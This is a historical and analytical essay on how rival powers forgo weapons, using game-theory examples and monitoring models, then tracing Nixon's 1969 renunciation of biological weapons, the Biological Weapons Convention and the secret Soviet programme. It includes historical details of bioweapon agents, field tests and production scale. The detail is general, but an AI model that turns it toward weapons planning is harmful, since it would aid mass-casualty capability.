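# How rival powers gave up certain weapons while still competing, and whether frontier AI could be treated the same way

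## What it means for rivals to give up a weapon

Rival states sometimes forgo a weapon, meaning they decide not to build, test or deploy one that they could have. The United States and the Soviet Union each held back from some weapons during four decades of competition, while both went on adding missiles, bombers and submarines. Such decisions fall under arms control, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies meant to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. The question of restraint between rivals has come up again with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, because the United States and China are competing to build them.

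A state that gives up a weapon may face a rival that has it, but if both build it, each may pay for the weapon and end up no safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the world spent about 2.2% of its economic output on armed forces in 2016, and that rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that arming would produce and save the money, though they seldom do. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

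### Three forms of restraint

That count includes only written agreements, so it misses two of the three ways a state can forgo a weapon. One is unilateral renunciation, in which a state gives up a weapon without requiring its rival to do the same. Germany did this in the First World War with a bayonet that had a serrated edge for sawing wood, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they found carrying one. The example comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Another is tacit restraint, in which each side holds back, without a written agreement, because it expects the other to do the same. The third is a treaty, which legally binds both governments and, as CNAS notes, helps them to be clear about what they have ruled out.

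The main evidence on how great rivals give up weapons comes from four cases of restraint. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons on its own. The two superpowers kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, at first informally and then under a 1967 treaty. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 they limited defences against long-range missiles. In 2022, three decades after the Cold War ended, the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Restraint failed in two other cases, the hydrogen bomb and the missile that carries several warheads. People inside the American government proposed restraint on each, but both superpowers built them.

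### The security dilemma and the fear of a first strike

Two states that want only to keep what they have may still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was directed against Britain, but thought the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the Royal Navy, which the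 Germans knew well.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe.

Nuclear weapons reversed the usual meaning of "defensive". Cold War planners worried most about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND research institute study, called a balance stable in this respect if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. It compared how badly a superpower would fare by striking first with how badly it would fare by waiting and perhaps absorbing the enemy's blow. In its analysis,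 cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side deployed them mattered more than the totals.

This is why strategists call a weapon destabilizing if it makes striking first more tempting or drives the rival to build more. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the reasoning. Fast, accurate missiles threaten the other side's forces directly and put it under pressure to "use them or lose them". An effective missile defense can also be destabilizing, because its owner might be able to strike first and then stop whatever missiles the victim had left. A submarine that the enemy cannot find counts as stabilizing, even though it can destroy cities. Maurer also reports that some critics doubt that weapons divide so neatly, or that a government can tell which kind its adversary is deploying.

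He also warns against reading every agreement as cooperation. Between the world wars the United States and Britain used a naval treaty to hold Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of theirs. Cameron (2020) similarly argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability only partly explains the superpowers' Cold War negotiations, which also served to protect their joint dominance over everyone else.

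### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival forgoes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State forgoes | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 5 in the first version, 3 in the second | 2 |

The figures are invented. Only their order determines the kind of situation they describe, and each version uses an order that Jervis set out.

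The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival gives up the weapon, a power gets 5 by building it and 4 by giving it up. If its rival builds, it gets 2 by building and 0 by giving it up. Building is better either way, so both build and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both gave it up.

In the second version, building alone yields only 3. Each state now does better to forgo the weapon if its rival does, so the only reason to build is doubt about whether the rival will hold back. This game is called a trust dilemma. Jervis uses the older name, Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all wait for the stag but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. Some writers think a race to superintelligence has this form. Let p be the chance that the rival forgoes the weapon. Forgoing is then worth 4p, since it yields 4 if the rival also forgoes and nothing otherwise. Building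 is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Forgoing is therefore better when p exceeds 2/3. The threshold is that high because, compared with building, forgoing loses 2 if the rival builds and gains only 1 if the rival also forgoes, so the odds that the rival forgoes must be better than two to one.

Both versions assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that America's adversaries do not, because they want to overturn the stability that Washington hopes to preserve. If he is right about a given rival, its payoff for mutual restraint belongs below its payoff for a race, and reassurance will not help. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* raises the more technical objection that neither game is usually an adequate model of international conflict, and that models need to address how states enforce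 agreements when no authority stands above them.

Letting the rival react answers part of that objection. In the first version, building alone yields 5. If both states promise to forgo the weapon for some period and one cheats, the cheater collects at a rate of 5 until the other notices, and then at a rate of 2, because the other, preferring 2 to 0, then builds too. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a fraction t of the period, the cheater ends up with 5t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + 3t. Keeping the promise would have yielded 4. Cheating on a rival that complies therefore yields less than keeping the promise if the rival notices before two-thirds of the period has passed. This threshold matches the earlier 2/3 only by coincidence, since the earlier figure was a probability and this one is a share of time.

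Faster detection both deters cheating and reduces the harm to the victim. If the rival notices after one-third of the period, building alone is worth 3, the same as in the trust dilemma. The victim gets 0 for a third of the period and 2 for the rest, or about 1.3 in all. Forgoing the weapon is then the better choice if the chance that the rival complies exceeds 2/5, so a state that can detect cheating quickly needs less trust. These figures assume that the victim catches up as soon as it notices. If it notices after a third of the period but needs another half of the period to build its own weapon, the cheater keeps its lead for five-sixths of the period and gets 4.5, more than it would get by complying.

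### Why monitoring can sink an agreement

How soon a state notices a violation depends first on what it can see from outside. "National technical means" are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to check compliance without sending inspectors onto the rival's soil. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that tracks arms agreements, the parties to the ABM Treaty promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or hide things from them. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with much of what the superpowers agreed on. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded some years later because by then each side could watch the other from above.

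Where the view from outside is too poor, the obvious remedy is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman's main contribution is to explain why states so often refuse. In their model one state may arm in secret and the other may watch it. An agreement has to satisfy what they call a transparency requirement: the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay. When the watcher relies on its own sensors, the condition is

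δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, at which point everyone learns of it, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round that has not succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheater stands to lose, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught, k is the cost of a round, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected gain. A weapon that is quick to build raises λ, a decisive one raises G, and either usually requires better monitoring.

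The second condition, security, is that what the inspectors learn must not help the watching state so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the bargain. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. If reassuring the watching state takes more openness than the other side can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that this result also holds when both states can arm.

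Inspections meant to verify disarmament can also expose a state's other secrets. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The office charged with hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so opening it to inspection would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. The 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles eased this problem by limiting inspections. American officials first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that they could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. The final agreement was narrower and included a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

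Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large races, but it may not have decided most of the failures, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Vaynman's later book argues that each side's beliefs also matter. Rivals who are sure the other will cheat sign nothing. A heavily monitored agreement becomes worth the risk only when something, often political upheaval on the other side, makes them less sure.

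### The five conditions

The example and the argument about monitoring suggest five things to ask about any weapon that rivals might give up.

- Military value is what the state would have gained by having the weapon. CNAS ranks it as the most important influence on whether states want restraint at all. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else is as effective, while most states have refrained from using gas.

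- Shared danger is harm that the weapon threatens to its own holder as well as to the rival. Germs can drift back over the army that released them, and debris from one satellite can hit another of any nationality. In the example, this is the kind of thing that lowers the reward for building alone from 5 to 3 and so turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

- A substitute is another weapon or programme that does the job of the one given up and lets the competition go on. States accepted a ban on lasers that blind permanently, and CNAS puts this down partly to the fact that they could keep lasers that dazzle for a while. A substitute also softens the blow of being the only one to hold back. If forgoing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the trust dilemma would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

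- Visibility is how well each side can tell whether the other is complying. Between the wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could follow in the shipyards. They reached no such limit on air forces, because a factory that made airliners could turn to bombers.

- Breakout time is how long a cheater needs to gain a useful lead, compared with how long the other side needs to notice and catch up. A battleship took years to finish. Coe and Vaynman reach a surprising result here: if monitoring were perfect and gave nothing else away, even a decisive weapon that a cheater could build quickly would be safe to forgo, because the victim would know at once and would respond exactly as fast as it would have without an agreement. That holds only while the victim keeps the people and factories it would need to respond, and a state that gives up a weapon may well let them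 go.

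## The United States ends its biological weapons programme, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. The United States had spent more than 25 years developing these weapons and held stocks of them, so Nixon was giving up more than the option to build them. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal, who called the decision the "only one item of true disarmament" of the postwar period.

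### The programme by 1969

The programme began in 1942. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked Washington for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use against Germany if Hitler attacked Britain with germs. Tucker (2000), in *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, writes that the Americans built a huge anthrax plant in Indiana, which was not yet ready when the war ended. Tucker attributes the programme's survival after 1945 to bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack.

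*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the three main sites that the Army's Chemical Corps ran by the late 1960s. The Corps did research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and open-air tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. At Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, it produced the germs and loaded them into bomblets, bombs and spray tanks.

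The Army stocked seven agents. The bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia could kill. The microbes that cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis were meant to make soldiers too ill to fight. The other two agents were toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. One was botulinum, which is lethal, and the other was a staphylococcal toxin that incapacitates.

Field trials had shown that biological agents could work over long distances. In 1964 the military ran twenty night-time tests over the Pacific under the name Shady Grove. An attack aircraft released a cloud of infectious bacteria, which the wind carried over caged monkeys on five tugboats lined up as far as 100 miles downwind. In the largest test the cloud was 32 miles long and stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. Tucker concludes that an attacker could have struck an entire city's population this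 way.

He also calls the American arsenal "large and sophisticated", but the officials who reviewed it in 1969 described something more modest. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, is the fullest declassified account of the choices before Nixon. It reports that the United States had eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver germs. The Army had approved a biological warhead for its Sergeant missile but had not produced it in quantity. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, of which $29.4 million went on research, development and testing. The United States therefore knew how to infect a large area and owned a plant that could make the germs, but it had not bought the means to deliver them on the scale of a major war.

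### How the review began

For years the US government had not decided what its biological weapons were for. A 1959 policy directive had allowed the armed forces to use chemical and biological weapons, with the president's approval, wherever this would make the forces more effective. The government withdrew the directive in January 1963, and no president issued another. Several agencies began studying the question that November, and Fisher, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later complained about the delay. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign affairs, still found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy".

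Public anger, mostly about chemicals, then made the issue harder to ignore. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep north of the site. The military's dumping of chemical weapons at sea also caused controversy. American forces in Vietnam had used tear gas since 1965 and were also spraying herbicides, which Soviet diplomats denounced as "a crime against humanity".

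Scientists joined in with a 5,000-signature petition. Bidgood and Revill describe it as calling for a policy review and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam. The Nixon Foundation, in *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), describes it as a protest against any further development of biological warfare. The Foundation has an interest in Nixon's reputation, and its version makes the petition fit his decision more closely.

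On 30 April 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study of the programmes. Laird wrote that he was increasingly concerned about them and about the government's "public posture" on them, and he expected criticism to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) sets out the correspondence for the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents. Morton Halperin of Kissinger's staff agreed that a study was needed, and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969). He asked the agencies to examine the foreign threat, the usefulness of the weapons, testing and stockpiling, and whether the United States should ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons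 in war.

Kissinger wanted the report by 5 September, but he moved the deadline to 5 October because the Defense Department was late with its contribution. Meanwhile, other governments were adding to the pressure. In July Britain proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, arguing that they might be easier to tackle first. In September the Soviet Union proposed its own draft, which covered both chemical and biological weapons and did not provide for inspections. At the end of October the American ambassador to the United Nations, Charles Yost, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position.

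### From the science advisers to the announcement

The President's Science Advisory Committee had finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. According to Tucker and Mahan's account, which Bidgood and Revill cite, the committee found biological weapons slower to act than chemical ones, less reliable in the field, less predictable and harder to store. It thought them of little use on the battlefield and of limited use for deterrence or retaliation. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed these findings on Kissinger. He added that if Nixon ended the programme he should publicise the decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

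Senior officials discussed a draft of the interagency report on 30 October and sent it back. According to minutes at the Nixon Library (2019), they told the drafters to separate biological from chemical warfare and to draw a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. On 10 November, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group finished its revised version, which put four questions about biological weapons to the president.

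- Should the United States keep a lethal biological capability? The case in favour was that it might deter others, cost very little, and would take too long to rebuild in an emergency. The case against was that nobody could be sure of controlling the area affected, and that the United States did not seem to need such weapons to deter a biological attack.

- Should it keep germs that only incapacitate? These might help in an amphibious landing, or in taking a position with fewer deaths. But most countries would regard their first use as illegal, and an enemy under attack might not see the difference between a disabling disease and a deadly one.

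- If it kept only research, should that include offensive work? Offensive research would mean mass production methods and new weapons. Defensive research would mean treatment, prevention and warning devices, though the officials agreed that even this required some offensive work.

- Should it support the British treaty? The main objection was that the draft provided for no on-site verification, and that the United States could not detect violations with its own means alone.

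Laird had come to favour ending the offensive programme and keeping research only for defence and as insurance against technological surprise. On 17 November, Ronald Spiers, who chaired the interagency group, advised the secretary of state to back this position. The National Security Council met the next day and agreed after considerable debate. It judged the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons to be "not great". It wanted to keep a strong chemical arsenal, partly as a deterrent.

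Congress also passed the Military Procurement Act, which became law on 19 November and restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and any biological agents, according to the government's first *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). These restrictions would have made the biological programme harder to run even if Nixon had kept it.

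Nixon made his announcement six days later. He said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. His written order, published by the State Department as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and confined the programme to defensive research. He still allowed the offensive research needed to understand what the United States had to defend against. He also committed the country to the principles of the British draft treaty.

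The same order left the chemical arsenal largely intact. Nixon repeated that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemicals and extended the promise to incapacitating ones, but not to tear gas or herbicides. He kept the stockpile for retaliation, along with most of the weapons stored overseas. He also agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, with a statement that the United States did not consider it to cover tear gas or herbicides.

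### Toxins and the destruction of the stocks

Nixon's order did not settle whether toxins were biological or chemical weapons. Bacteria produce botulinum toxin, but it is a chemical and cannot multiply. The American stock was small, mainly 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of the staphylococcal toxin. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff suggested classing toxins as chemicals, which Nixon had let the armed forces keep, and deciding their future by whether they were useful as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the classification.

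In February 1970 Laird's deputy, David Packard, told Kissinger that the United States could not yet make toxins without growing bacteria. Laird favoured research into making them chemically, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option to develop and stockpile toxins made by either method. If they had prevailed, the Army could have kept growing bacteria for weapons after Nixon had told the world that it would stop. On 20 February Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, however they were made.

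In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the agents, toxins and associated weapons. The inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird also proposed to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Destruction began in July 1971.

In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small store of germs and toxins, apparently in violation of Nixon's ban. The store included 100 grams of anthrax, about a thousandth of the amount in Laird's inventory. That was too little to matter in a war between the superpowers, but Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet Union's own programme.

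### Why Nixon gave them up

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have relied on documents and the people around them. Comparing chemical and biological weapons helps explain the decision, because the same officials reviewed both in the same months and under the same public pressure, yet Nixon gave up only biological weapons. The table gives the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's findings on each, with his decision in the last row.

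| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | After an incubation period | Mostly fast |
| American stock | Eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles, small amounts for special operations | About 30,000 tons of agent, of which 13,000 tons were old mustard gas |
| Yearly cost | $36.4 million | $172 million, including $67 million for tear gas and herbicides |
| Intelligence on the Soviet programme | Weak | Extensive, with gaps |
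| Time to restart production | Two to three years from scratch | Nine to twelve months for nerve agents |
| Nixon's decision | Give up | Keep for retaliation |

One common explanation is that the nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary as a deterrent. The record supports this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the officials also set out the case that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, and Nixon kept chemical weapons anyway. Chemical weapons had a battlefield use that biological weapons lacked. The officials believed that Soviet plans for general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets to be chemical. If Soviet troops used gas, a conventional reply might be too weak and a nuclear one might escalate the war too far. Biological weapons did not meet this need, because a commander under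 attack cannot wait for the attackers to fall ill. According to a historian whom Bidgood and Revill quote, "military men generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons".

The weapons' low military value therefore explains the decision better than American nuclear weapons do by themselves. Tucker objects that Nixon ended the programme just as it had succeeded. He calls Nixon's public reasons "demonstrably false", because the trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and because none of those in the US stockpile spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. Tucker seems right that Nixon overstated the danger of epidemics. Officials were divided on predictability. They listed uncertain control as an argument against the weapons, but added a note that, judging by the tests, users could control them except in a strategic attack. None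 of this contradicts the science advisers' more modest reasoning, because a weapon can infect monkeys many miles away and still be of little use to an army that already has faster and more reliable ones.

Some historians stress the fear that biological weapons would spread. Germs were cheap, and a poor country might use them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" against a nuclear power. The CIA had reported in 1964 that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles in acquiring some chemical or biological capability, and the 1969 review reached a similar conclusion. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead other countries into thinking that biological weapons were not worth having. The evidence that the fear of spread motivated the decision is weaker than the evidence that officials held it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group did not include the danger of spread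 among its arguments against keeping the weapons. It raised the subject as background, and remarked that if the United States gave up a lethal capability, it would want others to promise the same. Wanting such promises would help to explain why Nixon announced the decision publicly and backed a treaty, when he might have quietly run down a small programme.

Public pressure helped to start the review, which Laird requested because he expected criticism to grow. It explains the result less well, because most of the protest was about nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides, and Nixon kept all three. Tucker suggests that giving up biological weapons may have been a way to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon cared about more. A month after the announcement, DuBridge told Kissinger that the public response had been good,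 but that the administration still needed an answer for the critics of tear gas and herbicides.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Kissinger's former colleague, was one of the programme's main critics. He gave Kissinger studies that stressed the high risk and limited usefulness of biological weapons. *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, in the Meselson CBW Archive, lists papers that circulated privately during the official debate, including one on the Geneva Protocol in September 1969 and one on toxins in January 1970, about a month before Nixon gave up toxins as well. However, the president's science committee had reached the same conclusion as Meselson in the summer of 1969, and Laird also wanted to end the offensive programme. Meselson may have made it easier for Kissinger to agree with them, but it is hard to show that the outcome depended on him.

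Nixon also wanted to look like a peacemaker. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Kissinger was to tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson "couldn't have gotten" this or other arms control achievements because he lacked the confidence of the people and of foreign leaders. In private, Nixon was dismissive of the 1972 treaty that followed. Bidgood and Revill conclude that he had little to lose strategically and that he treated biological weapons more as a military or political question than an ethical one. Their conclusion fits the record, although his officials had warned him how long it would take to rebuild the capability if he turned out to be wrong.

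### What Moscow knew

Bidgood and Revill find no sign that Washington and Moscow signalled to each other about the decision before Nixon announced it. Kissinger did telephone the British ambassador the day before, according to summaries of declassified documents in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Earlier that autumn the secretary of state, William Rogers, had discussed the Soviet draft treaty with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in New York, but the Americans apparently did not use the opportunity to prepare Moscow for the announcement. If Washington had needed the Soviet Union to give up its biological weapons too, it would probably have tried to do so.

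The United States destroyed the weapons in public to try to convince others that its new policy was real. DuBridge had urged good publicity for the destruction so that the world would keep believing in the policy. The press reported it widely, and historians of the Soviet programme think that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers must have followed it. The government also published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted.

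It is unclear how much good this did. Sergei Rogov, a Russian scholar of American policy, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. This is one man's recollection, but Soviet officers had grounds for suspicion. In 1964 a retired American general who had run the biological programme claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Nixon's order still allowed some offensive research, and in 1970 his staff were unsure whether the defensive programme needed to keep any of its work secret.

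### The five conditions in this case

Biological weapons had little military value for the United States. American officials could imagine uses for them, but the country's other weapons already covered those uses well enough. Biological weapons might have been much more valuable to a country without a nuclear arsenal.

Shared danger mattered less than Nixon's speech implied. The germs in the American arsenal would not have spread from person to person back to the United States, although officials worried about controlling the area they affected. The United States also faced a slower danger, because it would be a target if its example encouraged poorer countries to build biological weapons.

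Nuclear weapons were a strong strategic substitute for biological weapons, and chemical weapons were one on the battlefield. A good substitute makes it less harmful to forgo a weapon that a rival builds, so a state needs less trust in its rival. In the worked example's trust dilemma, let s be the value of forgoing the weapon while the rival builds it. Forgoing is better than building when the probability that the rival also forgoes exceeds (2 − s)/(3 − s). This threshold falls from 2/3 when s is 0 to zero when s is 2, the value of both sides building, so a state needs hardly any trust in its rival when s is close to 2. American officials reasoned in much the same way that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, the British treaty would put it in no more danger.

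Neither country could see the other's programme well. American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was much weaker than on Soviet chemical weapons, and officials told Nixon that they could not detect violations of a ban by national technical means or other unilateral methods. The Soviet Union could watch the Americans dismantle their plant but could not rule out a hidden store such as the CIA's. If the United States had been relying on Soviet compliance, it could not have accepted this uncertainty.

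American officials also expected breakout to take longer than any warning they would get. They estimated that without a working plant they would need two to three years to produce militarily significant quantities. They had also listed the loss of expertise as a cost of keeping only defensive research. Nixon accepted both drawbacks because the United States already had nuclear forces and did not expect to answer a Soviet biological attack with biological weapons.

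## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

Nixon had given up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned them for both countries. The Soviet Union secretly broke it until at least 1992, with a programme far larger than the one Nixon had closed.

### From the British draft to a treaty

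The Soviet Union at first opposed Britain's proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to NTI, Soviet diplomats argued that the Geneva Protocol had dealt with the two together, and that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many neutral countries also disliked the separation, and the disarmament committee in Geneva reached no agreement in 1970.

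On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), called this a sudden change of policy after two years of Soviet criticism. Moscow's reasons remain unclear, but the Soviet Union gave up little by changing its position. It could keep its chemical weapons, and the treaty would make Nixon's promise, which a later president could have withdrawn, legally binding.

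American and Soviet negotiators worked out a common text, which each side submitted separately on 5 August 1971. A note in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* describes the two versions as identical apart from the title. The General Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the United Nations. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, after 22 of them had ratified it.

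### What the convention prohibits

Article I forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Other articles require the parties to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months, forbid them to help anyone else make such weapons, and commit them to continue negotiating about chemical weapons.

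The convention's wording depends on purpose because the same germs can serve medicine or war. A laboratory needs some anthrax to test a vaccine, so the convention could not ban anthrax outright. This means an inspector who finds a fermenter full of bacteria still has to work out what they are for. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that this overlap has led some experts to think true verification may be impossible.

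The Biological Weapons Convention set up no inspectorate and required no regular declarations. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action.

The American-Soviet text dropped two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a short history that the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg submitted to the US House of Representatives. American officials, however, had complained in 1969 that the British draft contained no on-site verification. Leitenberg and the officials probably mean different things by the term. The British had proposed that the UN secretary-general investigate complaints, which is much less than regular inspection of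 laboratories. The loss of the research ban mattered more, because without it a government could study how to make a germ deadlier and call the work defensive.

Neither superpower had pushed for inspections, and the United States was giving up the weapons with or without a treaty.

### Biopreparat and the scale of the violation

The Soviet programme was older than the American one. Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who wrote a history of it with Leitenberg, traces it to a secret decree of 1928. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that in the wars of the early twentieth century, disease had caused more casualties in Russian armies than weapons had, and that typhus alone infected 20 to 30 million people between 1918 and 1922. Soviet scientists bred natural strains for hardiness and virulence, much as the Americans did later.

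According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either account, Soviet leaders chose to expand the programme before their diplomats signed the convention. They wanted to use the new field of genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics, evade vaccines and escape detection.

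Much of this work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government created in the early 1970s and presented as civilian. One line of research, code-named Ferment, concerned weapons against people, and another, Ekology, concerned weapons against animals and crops. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the other main parts of the programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, put the total staff at about 65,000, including scientists, engineers and support workers. The table compares Leitenberg's figures for the Soviet programme with those for the American one when Nixon ended it.

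| | United States, 1969 | Soviet Union, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Three main sites | 40 to 50 facilities and an island test site |
| Agents | Seven in stock | 13 tested, with the means to deliver them |
| Production | One plant | Seven or eight reserve plants, able together to start making thousands of tons within a year |
| Delivery | Eight aircraft spray devices and some bomblets | Spray systems for medium bombers, and bomblets |

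These estimates rest on uneven evidence. The Soviet decision papers of the early 1970s are still secret. Most of what historians know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, and Zilinskas notes that even its managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Historians know least about the military laboratories.

The programme also achieved less than its size suggests. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, although others had reported one. The bombers could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so he infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

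### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. Such outbreaks happen, and Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had campaigned against the American programme, thought the account plausible.

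Meselson changed his mind after he took a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant. Livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before people fell ill, and bad meat would not have sickened people in a line. Outside scientists were able to collect this evidence only after thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet government, although the outbreak had happened in a large city and Washington had suspected its cause from the start.

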